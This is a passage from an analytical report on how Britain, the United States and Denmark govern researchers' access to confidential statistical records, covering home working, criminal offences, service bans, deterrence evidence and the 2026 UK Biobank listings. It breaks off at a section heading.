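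Canada also treats outside researchers as a kind of staff. Those who work in Statistics Canada's research data centres become "deemed employees" under the Statistics Act and swear an oath of secrecy. In Britain, researchers remain licensed outsiders. The Canadian and American arrangements give researchers an employee's duties, but the agency doesn't know them as well as an employer would. An agency sees its own staff every day, and a manager may notice if one starts behaving oddly. A sworn researcher spends most days at her university, so the administrator of the supervised lab may be the only person from the data service who regularly sees her. If she works from home instead of the lab, the service loses both that contact and the lab's cameras.

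### Where accredited researchers in Britain may work

An accredited British researcher with an approved project is entitled to use ONS's safe rooms, the SafePods, and the secure desks at the London School of Economics known as SafePoint. She needs two further permissions to work anywhere else, neither of which depends on the researcher herself.

Where a researcher may work depends on two permissions. The data owners set the conditions that determine her project's access level, and her employer must have an agreement with ONS called Assured Organisational Connectivity. To get one, an organisation has to meet physical, technical and governance standards, and ONS can approve it for office access only or for home access as well. The stricter permission applies. ONS explains that a researcher whose project qualifies for home access must still work in the office if her university is approved only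 for office access. Someone with several projects may have to work on them in different places.

These agreements place much of the responsibility on the institution. ONS reviews each organisation's certification every year, according to O'Donnell (2021). At St George's, University of London, the *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) makes a deputy principal responsible for the contract and has the research office keep a register of accredited staff. ARMA, the association for research managers in Britain, says the agreement assures data owners that an institution has "the right security infrastructure" for researchers to access the data from their offices. The number of agreements rose by 20 in 2024–25, according to ADR UK's *Data access across the UK*.

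Other services also rely on the researcher's employer. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, which links long-running population studies to health and other records, accepts only ONS-accredited researchers who work for a non-commercial UK institution. If a researcher breaks its rules, it can revoke their access and tell their employer.

Home access is newer than access from the office. According to the University of Dundee, ONS first permitted limited home working in 2020, in response to travel restrictions, and ONS and the data owners decided each case separately. Home access is now one of the standard levels. ONS has also dropped its strictest level, Level 0, which was for data that researchers could use only in a safe room. The most restricted level today allows SafePods as well as safe rooms.

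At home, the researcher must follow several rules that nobody is there to enforce. She is not allowed to use a phone while working on the data, except to receive the code that logs her in. The exception is sensible, but it means she may well have a camera within reach when the records appear on her screen.

ONS reported in a bulletin to users that a small number of researchers had broken the requirement to connect through their employer's secure network by using their own home Wi-Fi, "either accidentally or deliberately". Their accreditation had not prevented this, and the system had evidently let them in. In those cases, the requirement depended on researchers remembering it and choosing to comply rather than on technical containment.

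### Who may leave the room in the United States

In the United States, too, eligibility for remote access depends first on the data. One ineligible dataset makes the whole project ineligible. In April 2025 the Census Bureau listed six partner agencies that kept all their projects in the lab, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and a survey unit of the Federal Reserve Board. It listed itself, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics as permitting home access.

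The Bureau's guidance on tax records is inconsistent. The April 2025 list described most census data mixed with federal tax information as eligible for remote access. The Bureau's application guidance, revised in June 2026, restricts home access to Census Bureau projects that use only Title 13 data, which excludes any project with tax information. The newer guidance is safer to rely on. The difference especially matters to economists because the Bureau uses tax information in its economic censuses and related surveys.

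A researcher on an eligible project must also qualify individually. She needs special sworn status and must have started work in a physical lab. Her administrator then trains her in remote working and assesses whether she understands the rules. She designates a single workspace at home and signs an agreement vouching for its security and accepting the penalties for violations. If she moves house, the Bureau suspends her remote access until it approves the new workspace. The Bureau and its partner agencies have discretion over the final decision.

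The requirement to start in the lab is the only part of either scheme that could let a service see how a researcher behaves with real data before she works from home. This could be good evidence, because an administrator may notice someone who props the door open or argues about every rule. But the Bureau's published conditions set no minimum time in the lab and no standard of conduct there, so for some researchers the visit may be little more than an orientation.

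### Did accreditation or containment make home working possible?

Accreditation alone does not give researchers the right to work from home. The British scheme requires the same full accreditation for all three access levels, so two equally accredited economists can have different rights because only one of their universities has an agreement with ONS. The same economist may be allowed to work on one project at home but have to travel to Newport for another. Under the newer American guidance, a sworn researcher who takes the course on tax records every year still may not use those records at home.

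Comparing the two countries gives no support either to the idea that more vetting brings researchers more freedom. The Census Bureau investigates its researchers far more thoroughly than ONS does, yet it makes every newcomer start in a lab, which ONS's access rules do not require. Two countries are a very small sample, though, and American agencies may be stricter for other reasons, such as the laws they work under.

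The timing in Britain also supports this. ONS commissioned the training in 2017, and the accreditation provisions of the 2017 Act came fully into force in May 2018. Home working began in 2020 because researchers could not travel, not because ONS had come to trust them more.

Technical containment is a more plausible substitute for physical supervision than accreditation is. The files stay on central servers in every setting, so by 2020 a safe room mainly protected what appeared on the screen. Removing the room therefore exposed much less than it would have if researchers had worked on local copies. Most of the safeguards ONS then added for home users were further containment, such as a managed device and a secure network connection, and the employer was answerable for both.

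Containment made home working safe enough to allow, but it was not the reason for the change, because safe rooms already had it. Services allowed home working for convenience and, during the pandemic, out of necessity. Accreditation was still essential, because the Act forbids unaccredited people to use the data in any setting, and letting thousands of people view confidential records in private would have been rash without a training scheme.

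When researchers work at home, accreditation has to cover the risk that containment leaves open, which is whatever happens in front of the screen. British training gives ONS some reason to expect that a researcher will not leave records on display while she answers the door, but no evidence about whether she would photograph them for money. The American background investigation provides a little evidence about that, while ONS has only her signed declaration and the possibility of prosecution.

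## The legal duties and penalties that bind researchers

The British and American offences written for users of confidential records mostly concern disclosure, which means passing information to someone who should not have it. They rarely cover a researcher who copies a record and keeps it to herself. Data services deal with such copying through procedural penalties, which need no court and can include a lifetime ban.

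### The British offences

Researchers who receive records under the *Digital Economy Act 2017* are subject to section 66, unless the records come from a tax authority. A prosecutor has to prove three things:

1. The researcher disclosed the information to someone outside the Act's exceptions.
2. The information identified a particular person or company, either by itself or in combination with other published information.
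3. She knew that the disclosure broke the Act or was reckless about it, which in English law means unreasonably taking a risk she was aware of.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. The second element may be the hardest to prove, because researchers see only de-identified records. As section 66 is worded, only published information counts towards identification. If a woman tells her friends that she answered the Labour Force Survey, they may all be able to recognise her record, but it could still fall outside the section if no published information helps to identify her.

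The exceptions cover people carrying out the research and accredited reviewers who check results before publication. They also cover court orders, whistle-blowing and journalism in the public interest, among other things.

Section 67 is stricter about records from HM Revenue and Customs, the UK's tax authority. The prosecutor does not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, but the researcher has a defence if she proves she reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The only exceptions are research, review and the tax authority's consent, so a whistle-blower has no special protection. The Act takes the penalty from the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, and sets a two-year maximum for the matching offences involving Welsh and Scottish tax records.

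Section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* protects identifying information that the UK Statistics Authority holds. The maximum sentence is also two years, and again the prosecution does not have to prove knowledge. A researcher is not liable if she reasonably believed that nobody could identify the person from the information. Unlike section 67, section 39 does not excuse a reasonable but mistaken belief that she had permission. The table shows how the three offences treat an honest mistake.

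| What the researcher wrongly believed | Section 66 | Section 67 | Section 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had permission to disclose | No offence unless reckless | Defence if she proves the belief was reasonable | No defence |
| Nobody could be identified | No offence unless reckless | Probably the same defence, since she would think the disclosure lawful | No offence if the belief was reasonable |

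Training weakens these excuses. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) says its course is designed to stop researchers from relying on reasonable belief. A researcher who has just passed a test on how small tables identify people will struggle to argue that she thought her own table was anonymous. The policy also says ONS's position is to seek prosecution for every breach of the 2007 Act, unless the researcher disclosed the information unintentionally and reported it herself, or her reasonable belief is beyond doubt.

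### The American offences

Section 214 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code applies to people who have sworn to protect the Census Bureau's records. A prosecutor must prove that such a person published or communicated information obtained through work for the Bureau, and that section 9 prohibited its disclosure. Section 9 bans publications that identify a person or business, allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual reports, and forbids using the information for anything but statistics. But section 214 punishes misuse only if the person publishes or communicates the information.

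Section 214 does not mention knowledge or intent, whereas the section before it, on false returns by census staff, requires knowledge, intent or both, depending on the act. American courts often require a mental element even when a criminal statute does not mention one, so an accidental disclosure may not be a crime. The Census Bureau nevertheless warns researchers that Title 13 penalties can apply to accidental disclosures.

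The maximum prison term is five years. Section 214 sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* gives it as $250,000. The larger figure comes from section 3571 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, a general law on fines. It allows a court to fine an individual up to $250,000 for any felony, even if the law creating the offence sets a lower maximum, unless that law expressly exempts itself. An offence with a five-year maximum is a felony, and section 214 contains no exemption. The maximum fine can also rise to twice the gain or loss from the crime, so a researcher who sold records for $1 million could be fined $2 million.

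Official descriptions of the maximum fine still differ. The Congressional Research Service says only that the higher fines may apply, while the Department of Justice (2024) says that tax offences are subject to section 3571. In a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Volume 170, Number 144* (2024), a supporter of raising the fine for leaking tax information to $250,000 described the existing maximum as $5,000. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) would specify the same $250,000 fine and raise the maximum prison term from five years to seven. If the Department of Justice is right, courts can already fine an individual that amount, and the longer prison term would be the larger change.

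Section 7213 of Title 26 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to disclose tax information wilfully. Its main provision covers federal officers, employees and certain contractors. The Census Bureau takes on researchers as temporary staff and tells them that the tax laws bind them too. Section 7213A of the same title makes it a crime to inspect tax information wilfully and without authority. It is the only offence described here that is aimed at someone who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity and tells nobody.

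The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 covers information that federal agencies collect for purely statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. Its disclosure offence, in section 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires more proof than section 214 because the prosecutor must show that the person knew the law prohibited that specific disclosure.

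| Offence | Forbidden act | State of mind in the text | Maximum prison term | Fine in the text | Fine under section 3571* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, section 214 | Publishing or communicating | None stated | 5 years | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Tax records, section 7213 | Disclosing | Wilful | 5 years | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Tax records, section 7213A | Inspecting | Wilful | 1 year | $1,000 | $100,000 |
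| Statistical records, section 3572 | Disclosing to someone not entitled | Wilful, and knowing that the law prohibits it | 5 years | $250,000 | $250,000 |

*Or twice the gain or loss, if that is greater.

### What swearing in changes

Outsiders who take the oath face the same penalties as the Bureau's staff because Congress extended section 214 to sworn temporary staff in 1976, when it also raised the maximum prison term from two years to five. The 2018 law also names researchers with special sworn status among the "agents" it covers. The U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2022) requires these researchers to work under the "control and supervision" of an agency official but does not explicitly require the official to be in the room. A researcher therefore faces the same criminal penalties at home as in the lab, with none added to make up for the missing supervision.

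Researchers remain liable for life, so a disclosure made decades after a project ends can still be an offence. Section 214 applies to anyone "being or having been" a sworn member of staff, and the oath covers disclosure after employment ends.

The oath also limits who is liable. If the researcher shows a census record to an unsworn friend who posts it online, she may have committed an offence under section 214, but the friend has not. Congress closed part of this gap for tax records through section 7213, which also covers people who publish tax information disclosed to them unlawfully and people who obtain it by offering something of value.

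In Britain, liability generally extends beyond the researcher to people who receive the information. Sections 66 and 39 bind anyone who receives protected information directly or indirectly, so the friend could be guilty even though he never signed anything. Section 67 binds only the researcher and the people the Act lets her pass the records to. None of these sections sets an end date for the duty.

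Under the 2007 Act, a British researcher must sign a declaration that she understands section 39 before she gets access. Her signature makes ignorance of the rules a poor excuse, but unlike the American oath, it does not create her liability. The 2007 Act also requires the UK Statistics Authority to consider whether a researcher is "a fit and proper person", which the 2017 Act does not.

### Penalties that need no court

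A data service can punish conduct that no criminal offence covers, and it can act on less proof. The UK Data Service may withdraw access if it believes a user has broken its terms or does not intend to follow them. Its initial penalties include retraining, suspension for four, six or twelve months, and permanent bans from its most sensitive data or from all of its data. It can also refer the case to the data owner, who may add penalties.

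Some breaches lead to penalties for the researcher's institution and affect funding from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the main public funder of British social science. The table gives three examples from the policy's scale for data in SecureLab.

| Breach | Penalties for the researcher | Penalties for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data from the screen in order to remove it | Temporary or permanent suspension, and possible loss of funding | None specified |
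| Infringing SecureLab's security requirements | Temporary or permanent suspension, and up to five years without ESRC funding | One-year suspension and one year without ESRC funding |
| Sharing data with unauthorised users | Permanent suspension and permanent loss of ESRC funding | Five-year suspension and five years without ESRC funding |

The institutional penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. If one economist passes records to a friend, everyone at her university could lose access for five years, including colleagues halfway through their doctorates.

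The Census Bureau's penalties are lighter for a researcher who releases results without the required review if reviewers would have approved them. A first offence brings a suspension and a warning letter, usually copied to her head of department or dean. A second brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the release broke confidentiality law, the Bureau suspends her sworn status at once and may ban her for life or refer the case to the Department of Justice. The Bureau can also penalize researchers collectively by closing the research data center involved after two breaches in twelve months.

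Both services may treat researchers more leniently if they report their own accidents, but the threat to their colleagues' access gives researchers a reason to stay quiet. On appeal, the director of the UK Data Service can increase a penalty as well as reduce it, but cannot change one that the data owner has imposed.

Losing access or funding matters most to researchers who are building a career on the data, and much less to those who have retired or are about to leave for a job in industry. The criminal penalty for breaching their lifelong duty may be the only one that deters researchers in the second group.

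### A photograph, a shared password and a trip abroad

If a researcher working at home photographs records on her screen and shows the picture to nobody, she has not disclosed anything. She therefore commits none of the British statistical offences, and no offence under section 214 or the 2018 American law. If the records were American tax records, she might commit the inspection offence by looking at the picture later for her own purposes. In Britain, she could face a charge under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. That offence carries only a fine and does not cover information about companies.

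The UK Data Service's policy describes removing personal information from SecureLab as an offence, but its scale classes copying from the screen as "procedural". A researcher who photographs her screen could still lose her access permanently. The offences written for researchers mostly apply only after the picture has reached someone else. If she took it in order to sell it, she would not complete a disclosure offence until she passed it on, though in Britain she might be guilty of an attempt once she had gone beyond mere preparation.

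Whether a researcher commits an offence by sharing her password depends on who logs in and what they see, because sharing it does not in itself disclose any records. If a stranger reads identifiable records, she may be guilty under the British Acts, though where section 66 applies the prosecutor must also prove knowledge or recklessness. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that lending a password amounts to "communicating" the records under section 214. The 2018 law is easier to apply here because it covers wilful disclosure "in any manner".

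The person who borrows a login is more likely to be a research assistant than a stranger. Section 66 allows disclosure to a person who is carrying out the research, with no express requirement that the person be accredited, so an assistant on the same project might fall within the exception. Section 39 exempts approved researchers but not unapproved assistants. Under the American laws, an unsworn assistant is in much the same position as a stranger. A sworn colleague may be entitled to see the records, but the Census Bureau's rules still forbid anyone to use another researcher's password. The UK Data Service also treats handing over login details as a breach in itself. All these cases may be difficult to prove, because a log records which account was active but not who was using it.

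A researcher could take data abroad by logging in from another country or by carrying a copy, such as a photograph. Neither act is a statistical offence in itself, because crossing a border doesn't disclose the data. The UK Data Service lists access from "an inappropriate environment or place" as a procedural breach, for which it can permanently suspend the researcher.

A researcher who shows the records to someone while abroad has disclosed them, but a prosecutor may have trouble applying the law to her. British criminal law generally covers acts committed in the UK unless Parliament provides otherwise, and neither section 66 nor section 39 says it applies to disclosures made overseas. American courts start from a similar presumption, although they have made exceptions for some crimes against the government. Even if the offence does apply, the authorities cannot try her in person unless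 she returns or another country extradites her.

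## Whether the threat of punishment changes what researchers do

A legal penalty can substitute for physical supervision only if it changes how researchers behave. Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime, such as theft and assault. The evidence about researchers who use confidential data comes mainly from people who run or study data services, and from some published counts of breaches. It suggests that researchers take losing access more seriously than the threat of prison, and that neither threat affects their behavior much unless someone is likely to notice a breach.

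### Probability times severity

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against its likely cost. In the simplest version of his model, the threat of punishment deters an act when:

p × f > g

Here p is the probability of punishment, f is the loss the punishment would cause, and g is the gain from the act. Doubling p has the same effect as doubling f. This makes harsh penalties tempting for a government, because enacting a longer maximum sentence costs almost nothing, whereas catching more offenders takes staff and money.

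Suppose a researcher is thinking of showing a confidential record to a friend. She estimates a 0.1% chance of being convicted and a 20% chance that the data service will find out and ban her for two years. The table shows the expected penalty from each threat, assuming that a court would impose the maximum sentence and that she would serve all of it.

| Threat | Probability | Penalty | Expected loss |
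|---|---|---|---|
| British maximum sentence | 0.1% | 2 years in prison | 0.7 days in prison |
| American maximum sentence | 0.1% | 5 years in prison | 1.8 days in prison |
| Ban from the service | 20% | 2 years without access | 146 days without access |

Raising the maximum from two years to five adds about one day to her expected prison time, while the ban takes away an expected 0.4 years of data access. She might still fear prison more, and the five-year sentence outweighs the ban if she thinks a day in a cell is more than 80 times as bad as a day without data. She could also lose her job and reputation if convicted, but the 0.1% chance applies to those losses too, and they would be much the same under either maximum.

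Deterrence also depends on what the researcher stands to gain. An expected loss of 146 days easily outweighs the afternoon she might save by breaking an inconvenient rule, but it may not outweigh a large payment for a stolen file, particularly if she is about to leave research.

Supervision raises the probability of punishment in this calculation. Suppose staff and cameras in a safe room give the service a 20% chance of catching someone who photographs the screen, and the chance at home is 1%. With a two-year ban, the expected time banned is 146 days in the safe room and about seven at home. To raise the home figure to 146 days, the service would have to ban people for 40 years, longer than most careers. Harsher penalties can therefore compensate for only part of the lost supervision, because a service cannot take away more than the rest of someone's career.

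### Certainty and severity

Becker's formula gives the probability and severity of punishment equal weight, but real offenders do not seem to. The American criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little. An offender must be caught, charged and convicted before he goes to prison, and nearly all the good evidence that certainty deters concerns the first of these steps.

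Later work mostly supports this. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and found stronger evidence that more police reduce crime than that longer sentences do. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, David Lee and McCrary (2017) studied young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher sentences once they turn 18. If severity were a strong deterrent, offending should have dropped sharply at that age, but they estimated a fall of only about 2%.

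A very large increase in punishment can still deter people. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that California's three-strikes law reduced felony arrests by 17% to 20% among people who already had two strikes. Under that law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life, a longer sentence than anyone proposes for misusing survey records.

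Researchers differ from most of the people in these studies. They tend to be older, and anyone who has finished a doctorate can plan several years ahead, so a long prison sentence might deter them more than it deters a teenager. But they also have more to lose from being found out, even if they are never convicted, because they can be reported to their dean or lose the respect of colleagues. This gives them further reason to care about the chance of discovery.

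### The missing prosecutions

Desai and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, to their knowledge, no national statistical agency had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. Green and colleagues, writing after more than 3,000 people had taken the British training course, still referred to a lack of successful prosecutions. Neither group describes searching court records, so they may have missed a case, and one may have occurred since. But they know the field well and would probably have heard of a widely publicised trial.

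One explanation is that there has been little to prosecute. Ritchie and Welpton wrote in 2014 that fifty years of data access had produced no evidence of malicious misuse by accredited researchers, though accidents and self-serving shortcuts occurred regularly. According to Green and colleagues, genuine breaches of confidentiality are extremely rare and very hard to prove, whereas breaches of a service's procedures are fairly common and usually easy to prove. In addition, most of the British and American offences require a disclosure, so much of what researchers do wrong falls outside them.

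Fear of prison may also deter some researchers who would otherwise sell records. The lack of prosecutions is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with hardly any researchers wanting to sell records. The regular shortcuts do not rule out deterrence, because researchers may break only the rules that carry light penalties. Testing whether the penalties deter researchers would require comparing similar researchers under different criminal penalties, which none of these authors does.

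Agencies may also be discovering breaches and keeping them quiet. Green and colleagues point out that a data holder has an obvious reason to avoid publicising a breach. Survey respondents would learn from a trial that the agency had failed to protect somebody's answers. ONS nevertheless says it seeks prosecution for breaches of the 2007 Act, with a few exceptions. If ONS follows this policy and no cases appear, either it is detecting very few breaches of the Act or nearly all of those it detects fall within the exceptions.

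In Becker's model, deterrence depends on how likely a researcher thinks punishment is, which may be quite different from the true probability. Most researchers probably do not know how often agencies prosecute, so a stern warning could lead them to overestimate the risk. Green and colleagues doubt this because they think researchers do not see themselves as law-breakers and so assume that criminal penalties are meant for other people. That would explain why the threat has little effect even on researchers who have never wondered about the prosecution rate.

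Desai and colleagues say the OECD reached similar conclusions about criminal penalties, but its *Expert Group for International Collaboration on Microdata Access Final Report* (2014) is mainly about data that cross borders. It describes agencies' doubts about whether their laws apply abroad, whether foreign investigators would cooperate, and whether anyone could identify the offender. In a survey of EU members, only 12 said their law could punish someone on their territory for misusing another member's data that had come through the EU's statistical office. These doubts about enforcement don't show whether researchers fear penalties at home.

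The OECD's expert group advised agencies not to rely too heavily on criminal penalties and recommended administrative ones, such as suspending researchers or their institutions. Only 14 EU members said they had administrative penalties for such cases, two more than had criminal ones. The group also responded to weak penalties by suggesting a stronger technical control, remote execution, in which researchers submit code and never see the records, much as they do in OpenSAFELY.

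### Penalties that services do impose

According to Desai and colleagues, practical experience shows that researchers take disciplinary hearings and the loss of data or funding much more seriously than the threat of prosecution. This is practitioners' judgement, not a study finding, but it fits the evidence on the certainty of punishment, because a service can suspend someone within days and needs far less proof than a court.

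Figures from Denmark's statistical agency, Statistics Denmark, give some idea of how well such penalties work. Danish researchers analyse records on servers the agency controls and export their results. If an exported file contains individual records, the agency can close access for the researcher's whole institution. Its annual report on services for researchers, *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2022* (2023), counts these closures from 2014, when the agency tightened its rules on breaches.

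| Year | Closures | Measures to reduce breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24 | None listed |
| 2015 | 19 | Information meetings with institutions |
| 2016 | 20 | Seminar on data security |
| 2017 | 17 | Seminar and a new export system |
| 2018 | 9 | Seminar |
| 2019 | 5 | Seminar and a second version of the export system |
| 2020 | 7 | None listed |
| 2021 | 11 | None listed |
| 2022 | 1 | None listed |

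The fall is impressive, especially since the number of exported files more than doubled, from 110,000 in 2015 to about 250,000 in 2022. The new export system is a more likely cause than the penalty. Institutions faced closure throughout the period, yet the agency still closed 17 to 24 of them a year for the first four years. The number roughly halved in 2018, the year after the new system arrived. The seminars may also have helped. The table starts in 2014, so it cannot show whether the stricter rules had an immediate effect.

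Closing an institution's access did not always prevent another breach there. In 2021 the agency imposed 11 closures on nine research groups, so at least one group lost access more than once. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i FSE 1. kvartal 2021* (2021), a quarterly report, records two breaches at a single institution within three months. Different researchers may have been responsible, in which case the punishment did not make the first researcher's colleagues careful enough.

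Statistics Denmark became suspicious of its own checks because there was only one closure in 2022. It reorganised the work, retrained the staff who examined exported files, and found four breaches in the first quarter of 2023. Some of the apparent improvement in 2022 therefore probably came from staff missing breaches, not from researchers becoming more trustworthy.

The better checks revealed few breaches. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport 2 kvartal 2023* records one closure in the following quarter, and its *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice* (2024) records none in the last quarter of that year. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport 1 Kvartal 2024* reports that staff checked nearly 20,000 files in early 2024, about 40% of all exports. If the checkers recognise half of the forbidden files they open, someone who exports one would have about a 20% chance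 of being caught. This estimate does not apply to someone who photographs a screen at home.

The 2024 checks found breaches, but the agency imposed no penalties because it saw no pattern at the institutions concerned. The number of closures therefore no longer measures how often researchers break the rules. Statistics Denmark's *Kvartalsrapport om datasikkerhed og leveringstider i Forskningsservice 4. kvartal 2024* (2025) and *Årsrapport for Forskningsservice 2025* (2026) give no breach count, though the first still mentions data security in its title.

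Part of the change was deliberate. In 2022 the agency drafted a policy that would punish the individual more directly in minor cases instead of everyone at the institution. Under Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules*, it immediately suspends the user and the project when it learns of a breach. The institution must then explain what happened and what it has done, or will do, to prevent a repetition, and the agency does not accept mere statements of intent. It expects to decide the case about eight working days after receiving an adequate report. Penalties then depend on whether the user acted consciously and on the institution's record:

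| Breaches within two years | Thoughtless or accidental | Conscious |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suspension until the agency approves the report | Three months |
| Second | One month | Three months, and possible termination of agreements |
| Third | Three months | Six months |
| Fourth | Individual assessment, and possible termination | Individual assessment, and possible termination |

These penalties are mild by the standards of criminal law, but they are quick, and a researcher who exports a forbidden file has a fair chance of receiving one. The agency is also more lenient when a breach is self-reported. In early 2021 two of its closures lasted a month each, but it kept a third short because the institution had reported the breach itself. This leniency probably reduces deterrence slightly, but it helps the agency learn about breaches that its own checks might have missed.

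The Danish change also affects the peer pressure that Ritchie and Welpton value, which depends partly on the threat of collective punishment. They compare it to the pressure on borrowers at Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, who rarely default, partly because they fear exclusion from their community. Punishing individuals is fairer, but it gives colleagues less reason to intervene. It also gives them less reason to conceal a breach, and the published Danish figures are too sparse to show which effect is larger.

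Dutch policy puts more weight on severity. *Remote Access Maatregelenbeleid* (2022), the penalty policy of the Dutch statistical agency CBS, treats lending out a login token or failing to report its loss as a minor breach. An older CBS policy treats photographing or copying personal or business data from the monitor as "very severe" and provides for suspending the organisation. This makes sense in Becker's terms, because a photograph is much harder to detect than most other breaches and only a heavier penalty can offset that. But if the chance of detection is close to zero, the expected penalty is still very small, even when the punishment is severe.

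### Should training mention the penalties?

Services also disagree about whether to teach researchers about the legal penalties they could face. A predecessor of the British course included a quiz on the Data Protection Act 1998 before and after the session. Its replacement, Safe Researcher Training, leaves out detailed teaching on the law and its penalties. Green and colleagues call teaching this material "a terrible idea", but its omission has worried some of the organisations that require their users to take the course.

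One reason to teach researchers the law is that people can hardly obey a law they have never heard of. Even if they forget the details, they may remember that breaking the rules is serious. A researcher who has studied the penalties will also find it harder to plead ignorance in court.

Green and colleagues reply that researchers need to know how to behave safely, and that following the service's procedures will keep them within the law. A course built around procedures also remains useful when the law changes or when a trainer uses it in another country. They think threats do harm, because a trainer who wants researchers to admit mistakes and share responsibility should not begin by suggesting they are potential criminals. If the researchers then realise that nobody gets prosecuted, the trainer loses authority. Green and colleagues say that psychological evidence strongly supports their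 view, but their post does not cite any.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Safe Researcher Training warns researchers that misconduct can damage their reputation, employability, and access to data and funding. These are threats too, and they fit Becker's model better than prison does because they are more likely to happen. Ritchie and Welpton reject the model of the rational offender, but they also rely on researchers' self-interest. They argue that an academic behaves well partly because she will need the data again for her next project, and they concede that her incentives would be different if she needed them only once.

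Ritchie and Welpton also draw on policing research, which finds that people are more willing to obey the law when they believe the police enforce fair rules fairly. This is a good reason to explain to researchers why a rule exists. But mentioning a penalty does not necessarily make a rule seem unfair, since people can think a speed limit is reasonable and still want to know the fine.

Desai and colleagues, however, describe a case in which repeating the penalties for misuse apparently helped researchers learn the rules, whether or not it frightened them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, used to send researchers a document setting out the conditions for using its files. A review by Hafner and others judged the document adequate, partly because it was short and free of legal jargon, and partly because the application process kept repeating the penalties. The reviewers thought it fair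 to assume that researchers had absorbed the main points. Eurostat later replaced the document with a guide based on positive engagement.

Other agencies teach the law or the penalties directly, as the Census Bureau does in its annual courses. In Denmark, users must correctly answer ten randomly chosen questions on a guide that covers exporting results and the sanctions for breaches. Statistics Denmark extended this test to its users from 2023, when most of the fall in closures had already happened, so the test cannot explain that fall.

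Omitting the penalties from the British course probably does little harm, because researchers who use data under the 2007 Act must sign a declaration that they understand the offence. It is unclear whether dwelling on the penalties makes researchers more careful or only more guarded. A service could find out by randomly assigning new researchers to a course with or without a session on criminal penalties, then comparing how often each group broke procedures and how often they reported their own mistakes. Such a trial could measure only common breaches, because thefts are so rare that even a service with thousands of users would wait decades for a result.

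### Public confidence and blame

Agencies have reasons to want criminal penalties even if the penalties deter no one. The OECD's expert group considers the ability to punish a breach an important part of the guarantee agencies give to the people and firms whose records they hold. It argues that agencies will not share confidential data unless they are confident they can enforce that guarantee. If penalties reassure the public, more people may answer surveys, and officials may approve research they would otherwise refuse.

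Desai and colleagues suggest a less creditable motive for threatening researchers with prison. An agency that has done so can present any harm as the unlawful act of a person it trusted and not as a failure of its own procedures. Green and colleagues likewise observe that teaching researchers the law shifts responsibility away from the data holder. An agency that can easily blame the researcher has less reason to ask why its system let her export the file. The Danish procedure guards against this only on the side of the institution, which must show what it will change before the agency considers the case.

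Unlike fines and short prison sentences, bans also work even if they deter nobody. A researcher who has lost her access cannot misuse the data again through that service. This protects records from people who are repeatedly careless, but it comes too late to stop someone who needs to succeed only once.

Only the effects on behaviour and access matter to the substitution argument. A five-year maximum sentence may make a respondent happier to answer a survey, but her reassurance does not make her record any safer on a researcher's screen. In the earlier worked example, accreditation halved the number of attempted thefts. The experience of data services does not support that figure or any other, because thefts by accredited researchers have been too rare, or too well hidden, for anyone to measure what deters them.

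## The UK Biobank listings of 2026

Thefts of research data are so rare that even one documented case is worth close study. In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba, offered health records from UK Biobank. UK Biobank is a British charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. One seller claimed to have records on all 500,000. The records contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank traced them to Chinese hospitals with approved research projects. The fullest account is an Oversight Committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June. The committee's members already sat on the charity's board or its committees, but an outside risk expert advised them and wrote a separate commentary.

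### What UK Biobank asked of researchers

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. An institution had to show a record of genuine health research and be based in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Individual researchers had to belong to a recognised research organisation, and staff checked their backgrounds and screened their names with sanctions software. These checks mainly established that an applicant was a real researcher, so they were closer to British accreditation than to the American background investigation.

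The institution then signed a Material Transfer Agreement, which limited use of the data to the approved project, forbade anyone to sell them or pass them on, and required the institution to delete them when the project ended, usually after three years. The institution had to confirm every year that everyone with access was registered. From 2024, researchers had to complete training, including a course on confidentiality, before they could use the charity's online platform.

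UK Biobank describes these arrangements using the Five Safes. Under safe settings it lists the contract and its security requirements, and under safe outputs it lists a review of researchers' publications. Until 2024 most researchers could download the data to their own institutions' computers, so vetting and a contract replaced both physical supervision and technical containment. This took the substitution argument much further than home working at ONS, where the files never leave the central servers.

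The committee defends the charity by saying that the software behind today's secure platforms was not available in 2012. SecureLab had opened in 2011, but it served hundreds of social scientists. UK Biobank came to serve tens of thousands of researchers, many of them working with genetic data and scans.

### How files left a platform that blocked downloads

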